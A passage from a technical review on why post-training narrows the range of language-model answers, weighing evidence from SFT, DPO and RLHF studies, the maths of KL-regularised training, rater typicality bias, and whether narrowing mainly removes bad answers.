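"Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of them, a model uses a made-up tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Parikh treats this as a possible source, not a demonstrated cause. The smaller Olmo model and Tülu 3 didn't produce the word at any stage in 50 attempts.

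### The evidence for preference training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, instead attributes the collapse to DPO. Liu tested Zephyr, an assistant built on the base model Mistral 7B, with 200 questions from TruthfulQA. Each version of the model answered each question ten times, and software grouped answers with similar wording. Liu then repeated the test with Tülu 3.

| Model | Stage | Average number of groups in ten answers | Questions with only one group |
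|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 9.28 | 0% |
| | SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| | DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 | Base | 9.46 | 0% |
| | SFT | 9.02 | 0% |
| | DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Liu's conclusion depends mainly on the last column for Zephyr, where the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is an increase from three questions to eight out of 200. The average number of groups, which uses the answers to all 200 questions, shows almost equal narrowing at the two stages. It fell by 0.65 at SFT and 0.62 at DPO.

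Tülu 3's later training stages restored about two-thirds of the groups that SFT had removed, and the final model did not differ significantly from the base model. In Parikh's study, one-word answers also became slightly more varied between Tülu 3's SFT version and its final version. Tülu 3's later training therefore did not narrow the range further on either of these two quite different measures. Liu accepts that the effect of DPO depends on how developers carry it out.

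Zephyr's token probabilities support Liu's view better. The average entropy at each token fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, so DPO produced about 70% of the fall. However, Liu measured this along a single answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step. The result shows that DPO made the next token more predictable, but a model can still reach different answers when its next token is fairly predictable at most steps.

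A weakness of the grouping method is that the number of groups depends on answer length as well as training, because longer answers share less of their wording. When Liu raised the length limit for another model, Qwen3-14B, from 40 to 200 tokens, the average number of groups rose from 3.0 to 8.3 with no change in training.

Qwen3-14B also had the largest drop in the study. Its average fell from 9.26 groups in the base version to 3.58 in the assistant version, and the share of questions with only one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. Alibaba has not published a version from directly after SFT, so outside researchers can't tell which stage caused the drop.

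DPO also removed 23% of the base model's diversity in the Olmo instruction line, and earlier work on stories found the steepest drop at the DPO stage. The evidence fits a pattern in which DPO removes more variety when SFT has left more to remove, although in Tülu 3 DPO removed little even then.

### Does SFT create favourites or reveal them?

A large drop at SFT could mean that the examples teach the model new favourites, or that the base model already had favourites and SFT made it give them more consistently. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations.

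One study tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 using the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. After SFT, answers to most of the queries already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only a little. The same queries tended to produce the most similar answers at every stage. But a similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of repeated ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues found comparable scores for answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt.

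Fortier and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by counting the images in metaphors. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples from the small LIMA dataset and added 30 metaphors to teach it the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these metaphors used the test topics or the images the researchers expected for them.

The model then wrote 100 metaphors about each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common. None of the metaphors in the training examples contained those images, so learning the format was enough to bring them out. When the researchers taught the model a less common format, "Like [image], [topic] is", the most common images were similar but appeared less often.

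In the next experiment, the researchers added one metaphor about each topic and trained the model again. If the new example used the image that the model already gave most often, that image later appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. If the example used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Images of food, which the model had not used before, did not become common. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

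SFT can introduce new preferences as well as strengthen existing ones. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only strengthen existing ones, but in their own follow-up, the model learned the food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training examples. Seven copies are less than 1% of a dataset of about 1,000 examples. Developers' SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, so a common phrase could appear in them thousands of times.

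The experiment shows that a rare example has much more influence if it agrees with what the model already tends to write. The researchers tested repetition only for metaphors about time, and ran all the fine-tuning experiments on one base model. They also allowed up to 15 passes through the training examples, so the model may have trained several times on a metaphor that appeared only once in the data.

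### Favourites in untuned models

If the favourites exist before SFT, the right prompt should make a base model produce them. Fortier and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. With a plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

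Time was again an extreme case. With the assistant-style opening, Llama's most common image made up 51% of the answers for doubt, 33% for hope, 30% for nostalgia and 21% for language. Placing three well-known metaphors before the prompt, without any assistant-style wording, also made the answers more alike.

These results are strong evidence that answers can be concentrated without post-training. They are weaker evidence about where the favourites come from, because today's base models, including Olmo 3, have often been trained on assistant-style text. A base model that continues "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating earlier chatbots, which may also have favoured the river. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pre-training text, but they suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it had been trained on more text of this kind.

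For some topics, the most common image also differed between the Llama base model, the researchers' fine-tuned version and Meta's own assistant. When the researchers replaced the three example metaphors in the prompt with ones about nature, the base model used mist, seeds and fog more often. A base model seems to have several sets of common images, and both prompts and training can determine which set appears.

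Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, describe a similar process for random choices. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 fifteen tasks, such as rolling a die or choosing a digit, and started the models' replies in 100 different ways. Some openings were formal, such as "According to my calculations, the number is", and others imitated a pirate or a news bulletin. They collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

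The base models' most common answers depended on the opening. In one example, the most common digit was 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, nearly all openings led to the same distribution of answers, which closely resembled one that the base model had already produced after one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the most common answers in that distribution. Samanta and colleagues compare this process to a liquid that crystallises around a seed and then settles.

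The resemblance to the base model is less impressive than it seems, because Samanta and colleagues searched 100 base-model distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's answers. They were likely to find a fairly good match, especially for a die with only six outcomes. They also found that a distribution from one model family's base could match the other family after SFT, but they chose it with the same kind of search. The finding that SFT makes the opening almost irrelevant does not depend on this search. The later concentration did not appear for numbers from 1 to 500, and they could not identify a starting distribution for open-ended tasks such as naming a colour.

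Janus's older observations fit this account poorly. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, except that both favoured 42. Small changes to the prompt also had little effect on the base model, while a completely different prompt often changed the fine-tuned model's most likely number. Janus tried far fewer wordings than Samanta and colleagues, and used different models, so Janus may have missed a matching distribution. But the two sets of observations can't both describe what SFT always does.

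### The effect of the chat format

When researchers compare a base model with an assistant, the prompt format usually differs as well as the training. An assistant receives its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins, while a base model usually receives plain text. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that such templates themselves reduce the diversity of a model's answers.

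This helps to explain why "Sure! Happy to help." had such a large effect on base models, although it is an ordinary sentence and not a template. It also agrees with Janus's observation that text-davinci-002 was especially likely to give repetitive replies to questions and instructions. When Janus asked that model to imitate a program that prints random numbers, its answers were spread fairly evenly, but much less so when the same code was part of a chat.

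Part of the measured drop between a base model and its SFT version may therefore come from the template. A fair test would give every version the same prompts with and without it. The template matters less in comparisons between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, because researchers can use the same one for all three.

### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

According to Parikh's summary of DeepSeek's release notes, V3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, so they provide a natural experiment on the training that follows it. For V3-0324, DeepSeek revised the post-training and used outputs from R1, its reasoning model. For v3.2, it used continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning, without a separate pre-training run.

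In the Census, V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score of the 105 models. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. When asked for a language, for example, v3.2 sometimes answered "Esperanto" or "Swahili". In an earlier version of the study, Parikh repeated part of the comparison with both models on the same hosting service and found the same difference.

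Most of the difference arose because the later training made v3.2's less likely answers more probable. At a temperature of 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The later training also changed some of the model's first choices.

Assistants built on the same base model can therefore differ in how concentrated their answers are. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the work by Fortier and colleagues, that later training can do little to help because of preferences formed in pre-training. But the comparison can't show which stage is responsible, because continued training may have changed the base model itself and DeepSeek changed several things at once.

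Training on another model's reasoning is not a sufficient explanation either. It could explain V3-0324's narrow range, as it may for the Olmo reasoning line, but v3.2 has a wider range despite also having such text in its training history. The range was narrower again in two later models, v4-flash (1.89 bits) and v4-pro (1.81 bits).

### What these models can show about RLHF

The open models provide only indirect evidence about classic RLHF, because none of them was trained with it. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, and Zephyr with SFT and DPO. In classic RLHF, a reward model scores new answers that the language model generates during training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of answers. RLVR also uses new answers, but scores them without human preferences.

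Olmo's training differs from RLHF in ways that could affect diversity. Some of the preferences in the Olmo instruction line came from a GPT model acting as judge, not from people. Olmo's reinforcement learning also had no KL penalty, the term that developers usually include in RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point. So neither a small effect of RLVR on one-word answers nor a large effect of DPO on summaries shows what RLHF would have done.

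The most direct evidence is still the comparison by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, which found that RLHF reduced diversity below the level after SFT. This doesn't rule out an even larger loss during SFT, and the models tested are now several generations old. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the intermediate versions that researchers would need to repeat the test on current assistants.

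## Why would preference training favour a few answers?

The mathematics of RLHF describes what perfect training would produce. RLHF doesn't always narrow the range of answers, but it can turn small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Raters' taste for familiar text can also make common answers even more common. SFT can narrow the range without any reward if its example answers vary little.

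### The ideal result of RLHF

RLHF pulls a model in two directions. The reward pulls it towards answers that people like, and the KL penalty holds it close to the starting model, which is usually the version after SFT. For a single prompt, let *p₀*(*y*) be the starting probability of answer *y*, *p*(*y*) its probability in the tuned model and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*p₀*(*y*)]

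The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which earlier researchers had already derived:

*q*(*y*) = *p₀*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of reward/*β*, then divides by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to one. This distribution is the best possible because the objective can be rewritten as *β* ln *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between *p* and *q*. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when *p* equals *q*.

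For example, if two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, the better answer becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so the shares end at 88% and 12%. If the lower reward is 0, this split scores 0.143 on the objective, while an even split scores 0.100. Always giving the better answer scores 0.131, less than the 88/12 split, because the added penalty is larger than the added reward. The outcome depends heavily on *β*. At 1, the shares would be 55% and 45%, and at 0.02 the better answer would be about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

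If two answers have equal rewards, training multiplies both starting probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. A model that started with 60% river metaphors, 30% thief metaphors and 10% nonsense could stop producing nonsense and still use river metaphors twice as often as thief metaphors. RLHF can even widen the range of answers. If one answer starts at 80% and another at 20%, a reward advantage of 0.14 for the rarer one makes them equally likely when *β* is 0.1.

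### What the KL penalty can prevent

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the penalty helps maintain diversity and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the ideal model would always give the one answer with the highest reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every answer that was possible at the start keeps a probability above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse.

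That guarantee is of little practical use, because a user will almost never see an answer with a probability of one in a billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few answers to the goal of maximising expected reward. The penalty opposes that pressure, but whether it is strong enough depends on *β* and on the size of the differences in reward.

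GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that two common settings give the ideal distribution a single peak, so a model would collapse even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. The first is a weak penalty combined with varied rewards. With the penalty's weight, *β*, set to 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that started out equally likely makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The second is equal rewards for answers with very different starting probabilities, as when an automatic check gives every correct solution a reward of 1. The rare solution then stays rare relative to the common one at any value of *β*.

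The title overstates the second case, in which training keeps an existing imbalance but doesn't create one. If the starting model had a wide range of good answers, the tuned model would keep that range. Some researchers had hoped to protect diversity by measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the tuned one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction changes the formula for the ideal distribution but still preserves the proportions of equally rewarded answers.

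Their proposed change, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. The method picks the good answer that the starting model found most likely, as an anchor, *z*. Every other good answer *y* then gets the reward

*r*(*z*) + *β* ln[*p₀*(*z*)/*p₀*(*y*)]

The extra term cancels the difference in starting probability, so all the good answers are equally likely in the ideal distribution. When *β* is 0.1, an answer ten times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.23.

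GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to produce either "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. They also trained a small chat model on real user queries. Before this training, it averaged 4.01 functionally different answers. Afterwards, it averaged 3.96 and 3.88 with two ordinary methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the ordinary methods did not clearly narrow the range of answers on this measure. By average embedding distance, MARA's answers were no more diverse than those from the ordinary methods.

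The experiment with "1" and "2" also shows how real training can depart from the ideal. Equal rewards should have preserved the original proportions, but most runs settled on "1", which was already more likely in the starting model. A likely reason is that a model learns from the answers it happens to sample. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another has 10%, and the rest are wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update raises the score of the first answer four times as much as that of the second, so the gap widens. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this kind of collapse in RLVR with no KL penalty. In that case, the objective scores a model that gives one correct answer the same as a model that gives many, so nothing in it corrects the drift.

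### Do raters prefer familiar text?

So far, the rewards could have favoured any answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench, argue that rewards favour answers that were already likely. They cite psychological research in which people tended to like what was familiar and to trust what was easy to process. If raters carry this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, into their choices between answers, the reward becomes

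*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + *α* ln *p₀*(*y*)

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness and *α* is the strength of the bias. (The paper's version has a further term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the ideal result of RLHF gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p₀*(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/*β*)

Any positive bias therefore raises the starting probability to a power above one. Among equally useful answers, this works like lowering the temperature. If *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.1, the power is 5. Three equally useful answers with starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 92%, 7% and 1%. This shift comes entirely from the raters' mild preference for familiar answers.

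To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's likelihood under two large base models, averaged per token. The estimates of *α* were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, raters would prefer an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival about 59% of the time, instead of 50%.

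They also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was more likely under the base model in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, and clear, accurate writing may also be more predictable. In one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness.

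The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence that it causes severe collapse. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the estimates of *α* come from per-token averages. For answers of 100 tokens, an estimated *α* of 0.57 becomes only 0.0057 in the formula. With *β* at 0.1, the power is 1.06, and shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 51%, 30% and 19%. A *β* of 0.001 would bring the power back up to 6.7. The measured bias could therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on answer length and the strength of the penalty.

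### Favourites of the reward model

RLHF trains a language model to score highly with a reward model, whose scores can reflect preferences that its raters never expressed. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's biases. Among ten open reward models, those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, or bonds with others. The difference remained when the preference data and training were identical, and they traced it to the probabilities in the original language models. A reward model could therefore give higher scores to likely text even if its raters had no preference for it.

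Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) links some of their scores to how closely a text resembles the output of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The paper suggests, but does not show, that this happens because output from these families is common in preference datasets. If several developers train against such scores, their models could become more alike.

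In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested whether automatic scores agree with people on open-ended questions. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human judgements with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose score was the likelihood they assigned to the answer. The scores matched human judgements less well when the answers were of similar quality and when the raters disagreed with each other.

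Some of that drop would occur with any imperfect judge. When researchers keep only answers of nearly equal quality, there is little real difference to detect, and random error makes up more of the difference in scores. The test also doesn't show that reward models prefer common answers, but it matters for narrowing because an error in the reward affects the ideal result of RLHF exactly as a real difference would. If people value two answers equally and the reward model mistakenly rates one 0.2 higher, the ideal result is still the 88% to 12% split.

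### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, whoever is asking. The usual way to learn that score is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(*r₁*) / [exp(*r₁*) + exp(*r₂*)]

If 60% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the rewards differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This gap then affects training in the same way as a difference in quality would.

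In an invented example, 40% of readers like a solemn poem best, 40% a comic poem and 20% a conventional poem. Fans of the solemn and comic poems all rank the conventional one second, and fans of the conventional poem are evenly split over the other two. Readers therefore prefer the conventional poem in 60% of comparisons with either rival, and the solemn and comic poems tie. If the model is equally likely to write each poem before preference training and *β* is 0.1, the conventional poem makes up 97% of its answers afterwards, though only 20% of readers like it best. With a *β* of 1, it would make up 43%.

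Combining raters in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, according to the review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it, so a widely acceptable compromise can beat options that many people love. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse".

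*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL penalty, which combines a reward for entropy, and so variety, with a reward for answers to which the starting model already gave a high probability. A single weight, *β*, controls both rewards, so a developer who raises it to protect variety also strengthens the pull towards the starting model's most likely answers. The paper proposes weighting the two separately.

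### How DPO treats rejected answers

DPO has the same ideal result as RLHF, so the effects of *β*, familiar text and disagreement carry over to it. It reaches that result by another path. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, it minimises

−ln σ(*β* ln[*p*(*w*)/*p₀*(*w*)] − *β* ln[*p*(*l*)/*p₀*(*l*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and Rafailov and colleagues designed it to push harder on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

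The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, then the preferred answer drops to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several analyses in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers.

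The lost probability has to go somewhere. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), most of it goes to whatever the model already found most likely, which the thesis calls the squeezing effect. The softmax formula shows why. Suppose a rejected story contains the words "the old walrus", and the model gives "walrus" a probability of only 1% after "the old". One training step (of size 1) that pushes "walrus" down has this effect:

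| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | 60% | 68.3% |
| house | 30% | 25.3% |
| clock | 9% | 6.2% |
| walrus | 1% | 0.2% |

"House" and "clock" lose probability even though nobody rejected them, because the step raises each remaining word's score in proportion to its current probability. The push on the preferred story doesn't cancel this, since that story has different words at this point. If "walrus" had started at 60% and the other words at 30%, 8% and 2%, all three would have gained probability. Pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely therefore does the most harm to variety for the least benefit. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push in those cases.

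### Why SFT can narrow the range without a reward

SFT trains on example answers, without a reward or rejected answers. It minimises the average of −ln *p*(*y*) over the examples, which is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the examples do. If a teacher model compares time to a river in 90% of its answers and to a thief in 10%, a student that splits its answers 60% to 40% has an average loss of 0.55. Copying the teacher's proportions lowers the loss to 0.33. Minimising the loss therefore makes the student as repetitive as the teacher.

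A second teacher helps only if it favours different images. If it uses the river 80% of the time and the thief 20%, and supplies half of the examples, the student's target becomes 85% river and 15% thief. If it mostly uses a weaver instead, the student learns two common images. SFT can also pass on narrowing that reward training caused in another model, as may have happened with text-davinci-002.

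Skobelev and colleagues tested the more general idea that SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its examples, in either direction. They fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large social surveys and compared the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match. Before fine-tuning, the chance for three of the models was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough examples, all four models came close to the human level. For solutions to programming tasks, they measured similarity of structure. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it from above or below.

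These experiments used human examples, so they show that SFT can widen a range. They didn't test narrowing by teacher models, which follows from the same principle. With few examples, the starting model still shapes the result, and Skobelev and colleagues show that this can leave the range too wide or too narrow. They also prove that the chance of two model answers matching differs from the chance of two examples matching by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the examples to the model. That bound is loose for open questions. If the examples contain 20 equally common answers, two of them match 5% of the time. At a divergence of 0.01, the model's answers could still match up to 15% of the time, as if it had only about seven equally common answers.

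### How the predictions compare with the observed stages

The teacher explanation fits the Olmo 3 results best. The reasoning line, which learned from two teachers, lost most of its range at SFT, and further SFT on answers from more sources restored some of it. But simple copying doesn't explain why a rare example in Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiments had far more influence when it matched the model's existing favourite. That could be because the starting model still affects the answers after a small amount of training.

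Under typicality bias, common answers should become more common while their order stays the same. Parikh saw roughly this pattern in one-word answers, but it appeared at SFT, which involved no reward, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that preference training is the cause. DPO had the opposite effect on "serendipity" in the larger Olmo model, halving its share. Under the formula, this can happen only if the preference data gave other words a higher reward.

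DPO's results are mixed too. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, it reduced the variety of answers far more in the Olmo instruction line than in the reasoning line. The squeezing effect should be strongest when rejected answers are already unlikely, as they might be after SFT on a narrow set of answers. The small loss in the reasoning line doesn't support that, though that line also had less variety left to lose.

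The formula with a KL penalty doesn't describe Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which used no such penalty. The drift towards frequently sampled answers could still apply, and it would fit the large drop in range on school maths problems in the instruction line. The models that skipped SFT and DPO kept most of their range, so the drift seems to have been weak in them.

Classic RLHF is the method that the theory describes most directly, but it has the least evidence comparing diversity across training stages. In the 2023 comparison by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, RLHF reduced diversity in summaries, but Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Both results are consistent with the theory, because the outcome depends on the gaps in reward, the starting probabilities and *β*. Researchers would need all three to predict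 which result a particular assistant will show, and companies rarely publish them.

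## How much of the narrowing is the removal of bad answers?

A base model's variety includes wrong answers, rambling and text that ignores the question. Users lose nothing when post-training removes these, so some researchers argue that much of the measured narrowing is an improvement. The evidence partly supports them. Preference-tuned models can produce a larger number of distinct good answers than SFT models, because far more of their answers are good. But when researchers compare only the good answers, the range is usually still narrower after post-training.

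### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuned models keep most of the useful variety but put it into one longer answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version. Each model gave five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness. The last column of the table shows the average share of words that two answers to the same question had in common.

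| Questions | Model | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Average length | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| | Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| Open | Base | 3.08 | 149 | 0.11 |
| | Chat | 4.94 | 552 | 0.34 |

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but also much longer and more helpful. To find out what the chat model had lost, the researchers asked GPT-4 how much of each base answer's content also appeared in the chat model's answer. When the chat answer left out much of the base answer's content, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

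On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton-pluralistic" for a single answer that combines all the reasonable responses to a question. Such answers can make a model look less diverse when it has become more informative. If a base model says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the tuned model always explains both positions, the entropy of its positions falls to zero, even though a user who asks only once now learns about both.

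This defence applies only when an answer has room for several ideas, so it can't explain why models keep picking the same word or suggesting the same name for a café. Similar answers also aren't always comprehensive. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's, yet they overlapped more, at 0.45.

A comparison with the base model also can't show whether an answer covers the views that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's views that people support. If people hold five views on a question and an answer presents four, including three of those five, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. An answer that gives only "both sides" of that question could cover at most 40%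 of people's views. Lake and colleagues did not compare the answers with a set of human views, and the Llama 2 models they tested are now several generations old.

### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the answers are good enough to use. They tested this with 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt described the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched, even if their code differed.

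The simplest version of the effective semantic diversity score is the number of different valid programs divided by the total number of programs written. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, all different. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. A second model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 are valid, with only 14 different programs among them. Its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The second model repeats itself more, but a user gets more different working programs from it.

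The researchers also had models write stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity. The table shows effect sizes for preference-tuned models compared with SFT models from the same families. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive figures mean that the preference-tuned models scored higher, and the researchers treat figures above 0.8 or below -0.8 as large.

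| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | 0.97 | 2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | not tested |

Preference-tuned models were less diverse on the usual measures but more diverse on a measure that accounts for quality, called effective diversity. For programs, the gain in effective diversity came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning (an effect of 2.49), while the gain from DPO was small and not statistically significant. Larger models also had higher effective diversity than smaller ones, although studies that ignore quality often find the opposite.

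The defence is only partial, because the last row of the table shows that, among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. The preference-tuned models scored higher overall only because many more of their programs worked.

The result also depends on how much weight the score gives to quality. For stories, each pair's score is the product of the two stories' qualities and the difference between them. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.4 and differ by 0.8 score 0.13, while two that each have a quality of 0.8 and differ by 0.4 score 0.26. The second pair scores twice as high even though its stories are half as different.

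Another weakness of the pairwise score for programs is that it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52, while one that writes the same working program 32 times would score 0. Some of the gain over models that mostly write broken code could therefore occur without any new working programs.

### Separating errors from repetition

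Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure how much of the narrowing in the Olmo 3 models came from removing errors. They used six tasks with automatic checks and calculated the average embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If the distance among correct answers also falls, removing errors does not explain all of the narrowing.

Suppose post-training reduces the average distance among all answers from 0.40 to 0.20, and the distance among correct answers from 0.30 to 0.18. The total loss is 0.20, and the loss among correct answers is 0.12. Narrowing among correct answers then accounts for 0.12/0.20, or 60%, of the total, and the other 40% reflects the removal of errors.

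The table compares the base model with the final instruction model. The fourth column shows the results of this calculation using the average distances the researchers published, and the last column shows the shares they report.

| Task | Distance among all answers | Distance among correct answers | Calculated genuine share | Reported genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
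| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the figures roughly agree, but those for MBPP do not. The reported 38% may be the share due to removing errors, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%. The average structural difference between correct programs also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, where it fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the instruction model. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

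The very low share on HumanEval is less reliable than it looks. The average for correct answers includes only problems that a model solved at least twice, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model's average therefore comes from at most 23 problems, probably among the easiest.

The high share for instructions may be an overestimate, because an answer counted as "correct" as long as it met the checkable requirements, such as a format. A dull or rambling answer can pass, so some of the lost variety could be poor writing. Stories and contested questions have no automatic check, so the method can't separate errors from useful variety in them.

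### What repetition costs when a model tries again

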